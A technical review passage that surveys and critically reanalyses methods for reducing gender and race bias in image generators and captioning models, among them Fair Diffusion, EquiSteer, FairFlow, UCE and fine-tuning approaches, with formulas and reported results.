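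FairImagen has no rule for recognising such prompts. It probably keeps the Pope male because projection leaves plenty of other information in the embedding, including whatever links the word "Pope" to pictures of actual popes. The leftover associations that Gonen and Goldberg criticised may therefore be useful here, but the method cannot keep the Pope's gender associations and also reliably remove the plumber's.

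BioPro's threshold avoids word lists, but it measures how strongly the model's activations express gender, not whether gender is visible in the image. An image of a skateboarder seen from behind might produce a large male component only because the model associates skateboarding with men. BioPro would then leave the image uncorrected, even though the stereotype is strongest in such cases. The captions suggest that this happens but isn't the main problem. For LLaVA-1.5, applying projection to every ambiguous image reduced the share of gendered captions by only another 2.7 percentage points, so most of the remaining gendered captions occurred even with projection.

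The labels used to set the threshold are also judgements, because people decided from each photograph whether gender was visible. A developer who wants to avoid misgendering might set the threshold high and accept more captions that say "person". One who describes photographs for blind users might prefer more detail and set it lower. BioPro's formula includes a weight for this trade-off, but someone has to choose its value by deciding which mistake is worse.

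## Trials of correction while an image is being generated

A program can also correct bias while an image is being generated, when the unfinished image already gives some sign of the person's gender. Most such methods try to balance which groups appear when the prompt names none. One newer method instead corrects how a generator depicts a man or woman specified in the prompt.

### Fair Diffusion and distribution guidance

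Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, introduced Fair Diffusion, which adds a term to the noise prediction from classifier-free guidance. This term pushes the image toward one description, such as "female person", and away from another, such as "male person". The program picks the direction at random for each image. Equal odds should give equal shares, and users can change the odds to get a different split, such as 70/30. The user's prompt stays unchanged, and the program can use a lookup table to identify which prompts need correcting.

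Friedrich and colleagues tested the method on 150 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and counted a result as fair if women made up 46 to 54% of the images. The median fell within these limits both for occupations that had leaned male and for those that had leaned female, but some individual occupations stayed outside them. "Dishwasher" was especially hard to correct, probably because the word also names a machine.

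Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) tested Fair Diffusion on eight occupations with the same model. Women made up 50% of the doctors but 74% of the pilots, and men made up only 16% of the nurses. If every push had worked, all these shares would be near 50%. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) found no improvement on six occupations. Its imbalance score, which is 0 for equal shares, was 0.73 without correction and 0.79 with Fair Diffusion. Differences in the method's settings, such as the strength of the push, may account for some of the disagreement.

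Distribution guidance, which Parihar and others published in 2024, adjusts a batch of images together. It uses a predictor trained to recognise a trait from the bottleneck activations of a U-Net. During denoising, the predictor estimates the share of each group in the batch, and the program adjusts the activations to bring those shares closer to a target. If a batch of ten is heading toward eight men and two women, the adjustment raises the share of women until the estimate is about even. The method doesn't help a user who requests a single image, because it balances groups across a batch.

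Distribution guidance changed the gender split in Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures of faces from about 72/28 to about 52/48 without reducing image quality, according to figures that *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas, 2025) takes from the original paper. The method did less well on Kim and colleagues' six occupations, where the imbalance score fell from 0.73 to 0.41.

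### SelfDebias and groups without labels

Distribution guidance needs labelled examples of every trait it corrects. SelfDebias, a method by Vardhana and colleagues, looks for groups without such labels. It generates 2,000 images from one prompt and saves their bottleneck activations. Clustering these activations directly did not separate men from women, so Vardhana and colleagues trained a small network to predict the CLIP embedding of the finished image from the activations, and clustered the predictions instead. SelfDebias chooses the number of clusters that best separates the images, and can then split large clusters into smaller ones.

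During generation, the program compares each image in a batch with the centre of every cluster and converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1. Averaging over the batch gives a share Pⱼ for each cluster j. The program then calculates how far these shares are from the target shares Uⱼ and changes the activations h of each image to reduce the difference:

L = Σ Pⱼ · log(Pⱼ / Uⱼ),

h ← h − γ · ∇L.

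Here γ is the step size, and L is zero when the two sets of shares match. The target shares are equal for clusters at the same level, while clusters produced by repeated splitting get less weight.

L can be low without a balanced mix of men and women. Two images with shares of (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5), but so do two images of androgynous figures with shares of (0.5, 0.5) each. A classifier that must label every face male or female would not reveal the difference.

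With two clusters, which matched gender, SelfDebias reduced the fairness discrepancy for faces from 0.317 to 0.009, which is a gender split of about 51/49. The FID was 70.5, slightly better than the uncorrected model's 72.4. Vardhana and colleagues then used more clusters to cover age and race as well. The table shows the discrepancies, with the FID in brackets.

| Trait | Uncorrected | Distribution guidance | SelfDebias, many clusters |
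|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 groups) | 0.317 (72.4) | 0.024 (70.7) | 0.015 (87.1) |
| Age (3 groups) | 0.488 (72.4) | 0.194 (78.9) | 0.272 (87.1) |
| Race (4 groups) | 0.387 (72.4) | 0.188 (75.5) | 0.237 (87.1) |

SelfDebias corrected all three traits in a single run, while distribution guidance handled one at a time. But SelfDebias left more imbalance in age and race, and its higher FID indicates a clear loss of image quality. Some clusters mixed people of different races, so an equal number of images from each cluster did not give every race an equal share.

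The clusters carried over to other prompts. Vardhana and colleagues found them with the prompt "a photo of a person" and reused them in prompts about occupations. On a scale where 0 is an even split, the gender skew fell from 0.78 to 0.18 for doctors and from 0.86 to 0.06 for librarians.

Vardhana and colleagues also present the method as a way to correct biases that nobody has named. For "a peaceful moment", the number of images without people fell from 20 of 32 to 16 of 32 after correction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For "a fantasy creature", the share of humanoid creatures rose from 30% to 40%. It isn't clear that either change makes the images fairer, because a cluster is only a set of similar pictures and there is no general reason to want as many humanoids as dragons.

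### Text embedding steering

In text embedding steering, Kim and colleagues keep changing the prompt's embedding in response to the emerging image.

The program first generates a rough preview for each random start and uses CLIP to rank the previews from most male to most female. It assigns the target "male" to the half ranked most male and "female" to the other half. Each picture therefore tends to get the gender it was already closer to, which keeps the changes small. For race, the program sets a quota for each of three groups. A service that receives requests one at a time can't rank a batch, so it would need another way to assign targets.

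During the main run, the program estimates the finished picture from the noisy one by rearranging the noise equation:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε) / √ᾱₜ.

It decodes this estimate into an image I and measures three things. L_target is low when CLIP finds the image closer to the target description than to the alternative. The second term is low when the image still matches the prompt p, and the third is low when the change Δe to the embedding is small:

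L = λ₁ · L_target + λ₂ · (1 − sim(I, p)) + λ₃ · ‖Δe‖².

The program then adjusts Δe to reduce L, and the next denoising step uses the changed embedding. These updates run from about 10% to 50% of the way through denoising. Before that, the estimated picture is too noisy to be useful, and later changes mostly affect small details.

In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the imbalance score fell from 0.85 to 0.26 for gender and from 0.63 to 0.15 for race, averaged over five runs with 100 images for each of six occupations. A separate classifier, FairFace, labelled the faces, so the improvement can't come only from optimising CLIP's predictions. The FID improved from 259 to 226. Almost all of the gain came from the repeated updates. A single early adjustment to the embedding left the score for gender at 0.81, compared with 0.82 without correction in that test.

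With the method, generating an image on an RTX 4090 graphics card took 37.3 seconds instead of 3.2 and needed almost three times as much memory.

Kim and colleagues also report good results with the shorter prompt "a photo of a" followed by the occupation. Correction lowered the gender imbalance score from 0.73 to 0.19 but worsened the FID from 275 to 304. The uncorrected scores in this test of version 2.1 match, to two decimal places, those the paper gives for version 1.5 with the original wording. One set is probably a copying error, so the size of these changes is uncertain.

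### EquiSteer and cross-attention

EquiSteer changes the output of the cross-attention layers. Gaintseva and colleagues prepared it by running 126 pairs of prompts, such as "a man on a beach" and "a woman on a beach". The differences between the outputs give a steering vector s for each gender, layer and denoising step.

When a user enters a prompt, EquiSteer first decides whether to act at all. For each group a, it finds the image region whose cross-attention output c matches the group's vector most strongly:

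m = max (c · s_a), over all regions.

If m exceeds a threshold for any group, the program treats the prompt as naming that group and does not correct the image. The threshold is halfway between the average m for prompts that name the group and the average m for neutral prompts. The program runs this check, which the researchers call a gate, once, in one layer at the first denoising step.

For a neutral prompt, the program draws a group at random with equal odds and changes the output of every cross-attention layer:

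c ← (I − UUᵀ) c + α · s_a.

The columns of U span the steering vectors of all the groups, so the first term is an orthogonal projection that removes signs of any group. The second term adds the chosen group, with a strength α typical of prompts that name it. EquiSteer then rescales the result to its original length. It needs no batch because it makes the random draw separately for each image.

Gaintseva and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each of eight occupations. With correction, the average share of the more common gender fell from about 90% to 55% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 88% to 58% in SDXL, and from 97% to 60% in SANA, a diffusion transformer that keeps separate cross-attention layers. The share of men among nurses in Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 0.7% to 43%. The average distance from equal shares across five racial groups fell by more than three quarters in both SDXL and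 SANA. For body type, it fell by 31% in SDXL and 41% in SANA.

Adding the chosen group's vector without the other parts of the method left the average gender split at about 67/33. Removing the existing signs first improved this to about 60/40, but the model then drew men for only about 73% of the prompts that asked for a man. With the gate, that figure rose to over 99%. The gate also improved the split for neutral prompts to 55/45, which is unexpected because the gate can only switch the correction off.

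EquiSteer's remaining imbalance was larger in an SDXL comparison with FairImagen that used FairImagen's prompts and occupations. The average split within each occupation was about 67/33 with EquiSteer and 87/13 with FairImagen. Some of EquiSteer's remaining gap may be due to chance if the test had few images per occupation. When Gaintseva and colleagues pooled the occupations, EquiSteer's split looked almost even, at about 51/49, because opposite skews cancelled out.

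Image quality barely changed in Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL or SANA. But the researchers measured it using 30,000 captions of everyday photographs, many of which name a gender or describe no people. The result is therefore better evidence of the effect on ordinary use than of the quality of the corrected portraits. The researchers describe the extra computing time as modest.

A single gate for the whole picture also works less well when several people appear. If the prompt asks for a female doctor and a nurse, the word "female" may switch off the correction for both. In SANA, the average distance from an even split fell by 48% for prompts with several subjects or a complex composition, compared with 79% for simple prompts.

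### FairFlow and diffusion transformers

FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 have no separate cross-attention layers for EquiSteer to change. FairFlow, from Chen and colleagues, instead adds vectors to the image activations of the few layers that had the strongest effect in their copying experiments.

FairFlow learns these vectors by running the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in gender or race, such as a male and a female version of the same occupation. It adjusts the vectors until adding them during the first prompt's run makes the model's activations and predictions resemble those from the second. A penalty on large vectors makes them less likely to capture differences in background or lighting. FairFlow adds the vectors only early in denoising and rescales the activations to their original length.

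The fairness score for gender is 0 when only one group appears and 1 when the shares are equal. It rose from 0.08 to 0.60 in FLUX.1-dev and from 0.11 to 0.60 in Stable Diffusion 3. A score of 0.60 corresponds to a split of about 70/30, but the result is better than that split suggests if Chen and colleagues scored each prompt separately. With six images per prompt, even a generator equally likely to show either gender would then average only about 0.69.

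Scores for race rose to 0.49 and 0.66. Image quality changed little when FairFlow corrected one trait, but fell noticeably in Stable Diffusion 3 when it corrected gender and race together. The method added only 0.056 seconds per image. Chen and colleagues report better overall results for FairFlow than for Fair Diffusion, but the version of Fair Diffusion they tested adds instructions to the prompt, which the original does not do.

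The control experiments support the method more than the theory behind it. Using the raw difference between two runs had no benefit, so the training matters. But adding vectors at randomly chosen layers still raised the gender score in Stable Diffusion 3 to 0.43, achieving about two thirds of the full improvement. The selected layers are good places to intervene, but intervening at other layers can also change gender.

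FairFlow changes only the image tokens, but the activations of the text tokens also moved away from those for the stereotyped version of the prompt. The partly generated image can therefore influence how the model represents the text, as Chen and colleagues proposed. The result does not show how much this influence adds to the original bias.

### How generators show men and women at work

EquiSteer's gate switches the correction off for "a female doctor" because the prompt already specifies who should appear. The prompt still leaves her posture, expression and surroundings to the generator. *Strike a POSE Auditing and Undoing Gender Depiction Bias in Text-to-Image Generation* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) studied how Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Σ depict these details.

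They generated pairs of images from the same random noise, with prompts that differed only in the word "man" or "woman". If φ(x) lists visual facts that the prompt leaves open, such as gaze or held objects, then depiction bias is the average difference within the pairs:

β = E[φ(x_woman) − φ(x_man)].

Some of this difference may be unrelated to occupation, so the researchers measured it again with prompts that named no occupation. They subtracted that result to get the role-specific gap.

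To avoid choosing the visual facts in advance, the researchers had Gemini 3.5 Flash describe the images without mentioning gender. A program grouped phrases from these descriptions into more than 500 concepts for each generator, and the researchers fixed this list before comparing men with women. Gemini then answered a yes-or-no question about each concept for each image.

In images from all four generators, men more often performed a task or looked down at their work, while women more often stood idle or posed for the camera. The generators also gave men more of the tools, such as a firefighter's hose or a judge's gavel. The overall score for posture, activity and objects showed the same pattern in all 20 occupations, which ranged from electricians to hairdressers, although the difference was not always larger than chance could explain. The difference tended to be larger in occupations with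 fewer women.

The results only partly support the claim that naming an occupation triggers the difference. Men and women were equally unlikely to be doing a task in plain portraits, where the prompt named no occupation, but a plain portrait gives neither of them a task to do. The difference in head position is better evidence because it was also absent from plain portraits and appeared when the prompt named a job.

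Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator. The average difference ranged from 1.8 years in one generator to 9.1 in another.

No people checked the descriptions, but a second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, answered the same questions about 800 images. Its answers matched Gemini's on the direction of every main difference but not on how large it was, so the direction of the bias is much better established than its size. Women performed a task 6 percentage points less often than men in Gemini's answers and 19 points less often in Claude's.

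### When the layout is settled

Chakraborty and colleagues examined when the two images in a pair diverge. At each denoising step, they decoded the model's estimate of the finished picture and measured how much the layouts of the man's and woman's images differed. This difference reached 80% of its final size after 11 to 12% of the steps in three generators and after 25% in PixArt-Σ. The requested gender became recognisable in 90% of the estimates after 11 to 35% of the steps. Roos and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits had suggested a window in the middle of denoising, but when these generators depict people, layout and gender are largely settled earlier.

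The researchers then tested this by using one gender's prompt for the early steps and the other's for the rest. The final image kept 57 to 81% of the layout set by the first prompt. In FLUX.1-dev, it showed the gender named in the second prompt only half the time, compared with 71% in Stable Diffusion 2.0, 81% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 100% in PixArt-Σ. Starting with the man's prompt could therefore give a woman the man's working posture, but the final image could also show a man instead of a woman.

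### Averaging the early predictions

Their correction, Early Attribute Marginalization, avoids choosing a gender at the start. For the first K steps, it follows the average of the model's predictions for the two genders. After that, it follows the user's prompt:

vᵢ = ½ · v(xᵢ, man) + ½ · v(xᵢ, woman), for i ≤ K,

vᵢ = v(xᵢ, requested gender), for i > K.

Here xᵢ is the unfinished picture at step i, and v is the prediction that determines the next step. If a request for a man and a request for a woman start from the same noise, they therefore go through identical early steps, and the two pictures share a rough layout.

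The average also affects which layout they share. A diffusion model's prediction indicates how to change a noisy picture to make it more probable given the prompt. In mathematical terms, it follows the gradient of log p(x | prompt), and averaging two such gradients gives

½ ∇log p(x | man) + ½ ∇log p(x | woman) = ∇log √(p(x | man) · p(x | woman)).

The product on the right is large only when the picture is plausible for both genders. Suppose a generator shows 98% of male engineers working and 2% posing, but 40% of female engineers working and 60% posing. The square root of the product is √(0.98 × 0.40) ≈ 0.63 for working and √(0.02 × 0.60) ≈ 0.11 for posing. Rescaled to add up to 1, these give an 85% chance of working, whereas averaging the two groups would give 69%. The product makes posing much less likely because it is so rare for men. Real sampling follows this calculation only approximately.

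Other methods, including FairT2V, a video correction method by Zhong and colleagues, also act on only part of the denoising process. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that those methods follow a single prompt in the early steps and aim to change who appears. Averaging serves a different purpose, since the user has already decided who should appear.

On 1,000 new pairs per generator, the averaging method removed 58 to 72% of the role-specific gap in posture, activity and objects. It kept the requested gender in at least 95% of images, used about 1.2 times the usual computation, and did not reduce how well the images matched the prompt. The early phase lasted 21 to 40% of the steps, depending on the generator.

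An experiment compared averaging the predictions with two other ways of sharing the early steps, to test what the averaging contributes. The first used the prompt for only one gender, chosen at random for each pair. The second averaged the two text embeddings. The table shows how much of the role-specific gap remained and how often the requested gender appeared.

| Early steps follow | SD 3.5: gap left | SD 3.5: gender kept | FLUX.1-dev: gap left | FLUX.1-dev: gender kept |
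|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gender's prompt | 29% | 92.8% | 43% | 76.3% |
| Average text embedding | 28% | 95.6% | 44% | 84.3% |
| Average prediction | 28% | 99.9% | 42% | 98.6% |

All three reduced the gap by about the same amount, so the reduction comes from sharing the early steps. Averaging the predictions mainly helps keep the requested gender, especially in FLUX.1-dev. Starting both images with a neutral prompt also gives them identical early steps, but it removed only 31 to 39% of the gap, which does not fit this explanation well.

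Differences that form later in generation were harder to correct. The age gap fell by only 29 to 40%, and differences in expression, clothing and accessories fell by 13 to 28%. Women wore jewellery slightly more often after the correction. The method also changed the perceived skin tone in about half the pairs, a serious side effect for a user who cares about both gender and race.

Part of the improvement came from showing men at work less often. The share of women performing a task rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, while the share of men doing so fell by 2 to 6. The method makes the two images in a pair more alike, but it doesn't guarantee that either person is working. In one pair showing pilots, for example, both ended up posing.

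### How a reversed stereotype can look fair

Chakraborty and colleagues used two measures of the remaining bias that can give opposite results. The signed score adds up differences in both directions, so they can cancel out, whereas the role-specific gap adds up their absolute sizes.

Suppose women are 20 percentage points less likely than men to be performing a task and 20 points less likely to be holding a tool. The signed total is −40 and the absolute total is 40. After a correction, women are 25 points more likely than men to be performing a task but 25 points less likely to be holding a tool. The signed total is now 0, which looks fair, but the absolute total has grown to 50, or 125% of the original.

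The researchers also adapted Fair Diffusion to correct depiction, with a similar result. They gave it the concepts that differed most between men and women, and it steered each gender away from its stereotype. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, the signed score fell from 0.42 to 0.02, slightly better than averaging's 0.03. But the role-specific gap grew to 129% of its original size, whereas averaging shrank it to 38%. In one pair of janitors, the woman now mopped while the man stood by. Fair Diffusion also needed three to five times the usual computation.

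The absolute measure, like the fairness discrepancy, overstates bias in small samples, so it would show a gap even after a perfect correction. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, the 38% left after averaging was no larger than chance would produce. In the other three generators, the figure was 11 to 20 percentage points above the typical chance level, so some of the bias in posture, activity and objects remained.

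## Trials of correction written into a model's weights

A correction applied during generation has to be included every time the model is run, and it often makes each image take longer. If the model's weights are changed instead, an ordinary prompt is enough. Most studies of this approach report the gender gap, which is the difference between the shares of men and women in the images. A gap of 0.67 means a split of about 84/16.

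### Fine-tuning toward target shares

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate a set of images. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) instead generated batches of images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and adjusted the model's weights to bring the share of each demographic group closer to a target. Because no single picture of a male doctor is wrong, the method first selects which images in a batch should change.

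A classifier estimates how likely each face is to belong to each group. The program draws one label per image at random from the target distribution and hands out the labels in the way that requires the least total change:

σ* = arg min Σ ‖pᵢ − u_σ(i)‖.

Here pᵢ contains the group probabilities for image i, and u_σ(i) is the label that assignment σ gives it. The program goes through all possible draws, or a large sample of them, and sets each image's target to the label that image receives most often.

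Suppose a batch contains four faces with male probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and the target is an even split. The last face gets the label "female" whenever the draw contains at least one "female", which happens 94% of the time. The third face gets that label only 69% of the time. The program ignores any label that a face gets less than 80% of the time, so it pushes the last face toward "female", keeps the first one male and leaves the middle two alone.

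Two penalties limit other changes. One keeps each image similar to what the original model generates from the same noise, and the other keeps faces realistic. The exact gradient multiplies effects across all denoising steps and becomes so large and erratic that a test run made no progress in 1,000 rounds. Shen and colleagues solved this by simplifying the gradient, treating the noisy image at each step as fixed.

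The researchers tuned the text encoder with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They used 1,000 occupation prompts and collections of labelled faces for the classifiers, but the method needs no pictures of people at work. Tuning took about 48 hours on eight A100 chips.

For 50 occupations not used in training, the gender gap fell from 0.67 to 0.23, which is equivalent to a split of about 62/38. Correcting gender and race together reduced the gap to 0.16. The average difference between the shares of four racial groups fell from 0.42 to 0.09. If the three smaller groups were equally common, the largest group's share would have fallen from 88% to 39%. The racial correction carried over less well to captions such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", for which the difference fell only from 0.39 to 0.30. The automated prompt search described earlier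 also found wording that still skewed this model's images.

Traits left out of the target sometimes shifted. Correcting race alone raised the gender gap to 0.74. Correcting gender and race together lowered the share of older people from 20% to 15%. Adding a 25% target for age brought that share to 24.8%.

The images matched their prompts as well as before. In a small set of images, the lead author noticed some unnatural skin, noisier cartoons and a less recognisable likeness of Snoop Dogg. Tuning the U-Net instead of the text encoder produced some faces that the classifier assigned to one gender but looked like the other, so the model had partly learned to fool the classifier. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the text encoder, which *LightFair* also does.

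### Unified concept editing

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate new weights with a formula instead of training them. Their method, UCE, changes the cross-attention matrices that turn a word's embedding c into a key and a value. For each matrix W, they list concepts to edit, E, with new outputs v*, and concepts to preserve, P. They then minimise

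Σ_E ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution:

W = (Σ_E vᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼ cⱼᵀ) (Σ_E cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹.

An invented example shows why the second list matters. Let W have one row, so that it outputs a single number, the male lean. "Doctor" is at (1, 0), "teacher" is at (0.8, 0.6), and W_old is (1, 0), which gives them leans of 1 and 0.8. The smallest change that brings "doctor" to 0 is W = (0, 0), but this also brings "teacher" to 0. With "teacher" on the preserved list, the formula gives W = (0, 1.33), which keeps "teacher" at 0.8 but moves an unlisted word at (0, 1) from 0 to 1.33. In practice, UCE also preserves the response along every coordinate axis, which limits such side effects and ensures that the inverse exists.

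To balance a profession, UCE adds attribute embeddings such as "male" and "female" to its target:

v* = W_old (c + α₁a₁ + … + αₚaₚ).

The program finds the strengths α by trial. It generates test images, uses CLIP to count the images showing each group, sets each α in proportion to the distance from the target share, and recalculates W. Once a profession is within 5 percentage points of its target, the program moves it to the preserved list and continues with the rest. The method needs only lists of words, and the edit takes less than a minute, not counting the time to generate the test images.

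Across 36 professions, the average gender gap in Stable Diffusion fell from 0.67 to 0.22. The gap fell from 1.00 to 0.06 for construction workers but only from 0.90 to 0.51 for developers. Some professions that had been nearly balanced became less balanced, including counselors, whose gap rose from 0.06 to 0.40. A gap of 0.06 is only 3 percentage points from an even split, so counselors should have been on the preserved list almost from the start, which suggests that the list doesn't fully protect the professions on it.

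When Shen and colleagues tested UCE, the gender gap fell only to 0.59. They used different occupations and prompts, and a method that edits a fixed list of words may have little effect on words outside that list.

For race, Gandikota and colleagues show example images but no measurements. They warn that race and gender are linked. The original model generated 48% men for "a black person" but 96% for "a native american person", so increasing the share of Native Americans could also increase the share of men.

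### Balanced preferences in unified models

Unified models, which generate images token by token, need a different method. Liu and colleagues had traced most of the bias in VILA-U to its language model, so they retrained the way it chooses image tokens. They used FLUX.1-dev to generate 10,000 images for each of six groups (men, women, and White, Black, Asian and Indian people) and paired the images with captions that named no group.

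After ordinary fine-tuning on these images, they added a balanced preference loss. For two images y₁ and y₂ of different groups and the same neutral prompt x, it compares the odds of generating each:

odds(y) = P(y | x) / (1 − P(y | x)),

r = odds(y₁) / odds(y₂),

L = log[1 + (r / (1 + r) − ½)²].

Equal odds give a loss of 0. If the man's image has four times the odds of the woman's, r / (1 + r) is 0.8 and the loss is about 0.09. The loss is the same if the woman's image has four times the odds. A loss of 0 doesn't guarantee equal shares, because the model could give two particular training images equal odds and still draw men more often.

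The table compares the full method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same balanced images. The race measure is the average difference between the shares of four groups.

| VILA-U | Gender gap, correcting gender | Race measure, correcting race | Gender gap, correcting both | Race measure, correcting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
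| With balanced preference loss | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Most of the improvement came from the balanced images, and the special loss helped in only two of the four comparisons. In the gender test, both versions lowered an image-quality score from 0.84 to 0.77, although the loss improved the Inception Score. Correcting only gender left race about as skewed as before.

Liu and colleagues also trained VILA-U to describe the people in the same images. This barely changed the images it generated, leaving a gender gap of 0.83. Teaching a model to recognise different groups is therefore not enough to make it draw them equally often.

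### Rewarding sets of images

Reward models can push a generator toward particular groups, but a reward can also favour balance. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, score images in sets of k. For each group, their method, MultiMaxPO, counts only the image that shows that group most clearly, then adds up these best scores. If each image clearly belongs to one group, and group d appears with probability q_d, the expected score is

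Σ [1 − (1 − q_d)ᵏ].

This value is highest when all groups are equally likely. With k = 5, a small increase in a group's probability raises the value about 500 times as much when the group is at 5% as when it is at 80%.

Training required 1,080 prompts about people and used CLIP to score the images. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, racial balance across 200 new occupation prompts improved by the equivalent of the largest of five groups shrinking from 60% to 38% of people, with the rest split equally among the other four. This result comes from FairFace, which the training did not use. Image quality and the match with the prompt held steady, and the model did not add people to scenes without them.

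But these figures combine all the occupations. When 16 images were generated from a single prompt, all five groups appeared in only 19% of batches, up from 9%. A generator equally likely to show each group would do so in 86%.

In FLUX.1-dev, general prompts about people produced images skewed toward one gender, while occupation prompts produced images skewed toward the other. Training on occupation prompts improved gender balance for occupations, but training on the general prompts did not.

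### Changing the guidance scale

A correction can weaken when the guidance scale changes, even if nobody retrains the model. Kim and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with two corrections set up for the default scale of 7.5, Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning and UCE. Varying the scale from 2.5 to 12.5 changed the share of women in an average occupation by 19.3 percentage points with fine-tuning and 13.2 with UCE.

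Their remedy, StayFair, keeps the corrected model's prediction at scale 7.5. For other scales, it adds or subtracts guidance calculated with an empty prompt shifted along the gender direction. This reduced the ranges to 9.4 and 7.6 points, less than when they fitted the corrections for several scales.

### Whether corrections survive later fine-tuning

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, used UCE to correct gender bias in Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model in four ways. They used full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA to teach it the style of the manga series Naruto from 1,220 images. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, while DoRA is a variant of LoRA that trains the size and direction of the weights separately. The fourth method, DreamBooth, teaches a model a single subject, such as a particular dog, from three to five pictures.

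They measured the gender gap for CEOs, teachers, housekeepers, farmers, lawyers and hairdressers. The last column gives the average size of the change across the six professions, whether toward balance or away from it.

| Later fine-tuning | Gap without UCE | Gap with UCE | Average change after UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.55 | – |
| Full | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.115 |
| DoRA | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.115 |
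| LoRA | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.115 |
| DreamBooth | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.057 |

He and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning and DoRA undid the correction more than LoRA and DreamBooth did. The averages don't support this for LoRA, which ties with full fine-tuning and DoRA at 0.115. Four of the six professions were more balanced after LoRA than before it. In a separate test on unsafe content, LoRA undid the correction most. Annotators marked 2 of 50 images as unsafe after the UCE edit, compared with 11 after LoRA, 8 after full fine-tuning and 5 after DoRA.

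The gender changes could also be chance. With the stated 30 images per profession, two independent samples from the same model would differ by about 0.17 on average. Some of the reported gaps, such as 0.98, are impossible with 30 images, so the samples may have been larger. According to He and colleagues, DreamBooth froze the model and trained only a new token. If so, prompts without that token should have given the same results as before, and the 0.057 is noise.

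Models corrected with UCE had an average gap 0.22 lower than uncorrected models before the later fine-tuning, and 0.16 to 0.28 lower afterwards. Much of the correction therefore seems to have survived, although it was weak from the start.

### Correcting models that other people adapt

Someone who releases a corrected open model can't control what others train it on. Training on a collection of mostly male characters might shift the gender balance more than the choice between LoRA and DoRA, but He and colleagues tried only one style collection. Shen and colleagues distribute their corrections as separate add-on files, which users can leave out.

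He and colleagues recommend reapplying beneficial edits after fine-tuning. This takes little computation with UCE, but UCE often produced noisy images when they tried it on SDXL. Repeating Shen and colleagues' training would take another two days on eight chips. Whoever adapts the model also has to measure the group shares again.

Neither Onoda and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues report testing their 2026 methods after further fine-tuning. Research on lasting corrections has gone further for unsafe content. In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (2025), Li, Gu and colleagues found that leading methods for removing such content largely failed after fine-tuning on harmless images, and they designed ResAlign to withstand such fine-tuning. Adapting ResAlign to demographic bias may not be straightforward, because a shift toward either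 men or women would upset an even split, whereas a model that has to avoid nudity can fail only by producing it.

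## Trials of correction in models that write about images

A vision-language model can show bias in several ways when it writes a caption or answers a question. It may assign a gender to someone whose gender isn't visible, as in the tests with faceless workers. It may get a visible trait wrong, for instance by calling a female firefighter "he". It may also describe two people differently when their images match except for race or gender. *FairLLaVA* (2026) reports that a model for writing radiology reports left out important conditions for some groups of patients.

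To measure errors about gender, Jung, Chai and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Logit Adjustment for Debiasing Multimodal Language Models*, score captions by

C = √(E² + (E_women − E_men)²),

where E is the percentage of captions with the wrong gender. Neutral wording counts as correct even when gender is visible, so a model that never mentions gender gets a perfect score of 0.

### Changing the probabilities of words

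Before writing each token, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. Jung and colleagues leave the model's activations alone and change only these logits:

z′ᵢ = zᵢ − λ(α − s)βᵢ.

A small classifier estimates the person's gender from the image as a value s between −1 (say, male) and 1 (female). A second classifier rates the text so far on the same scale, giving a value α. The researchers compute a score βᵢ once in advance for how strongly token i signals a gender, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The program applies the correction only when the model is about to write a token with a noticeable gender score.

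Suppose the image classifier gives 0.9, but the text so far scores −0.8 because it says "a man". With λ = 2, each word's logit changes by 3.4β. If β is 0.7 for "she" and −0.7 for "he", the odds of "she" over "he" increase by a factor of about 117. A second version of the method instead lowers the logits of words for either gender to encourage neutral wording.

The table shows the score C. The first two models captioned everyday photographs from the COCO collection, and the others described photographs from FACET, where experts labeled people's traits.

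| Model | Uncorrected | Matched to the image | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-CAP | 2.91 | 2.34 | 2.42 |
| BLIP | 2.52 | 2.30 | 1.69 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 6.91 | 6.71 | 5.96 |
| PaliGemma | 5.72 | 5.24 | 3.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2.11 | 1.94 | 0.03 |

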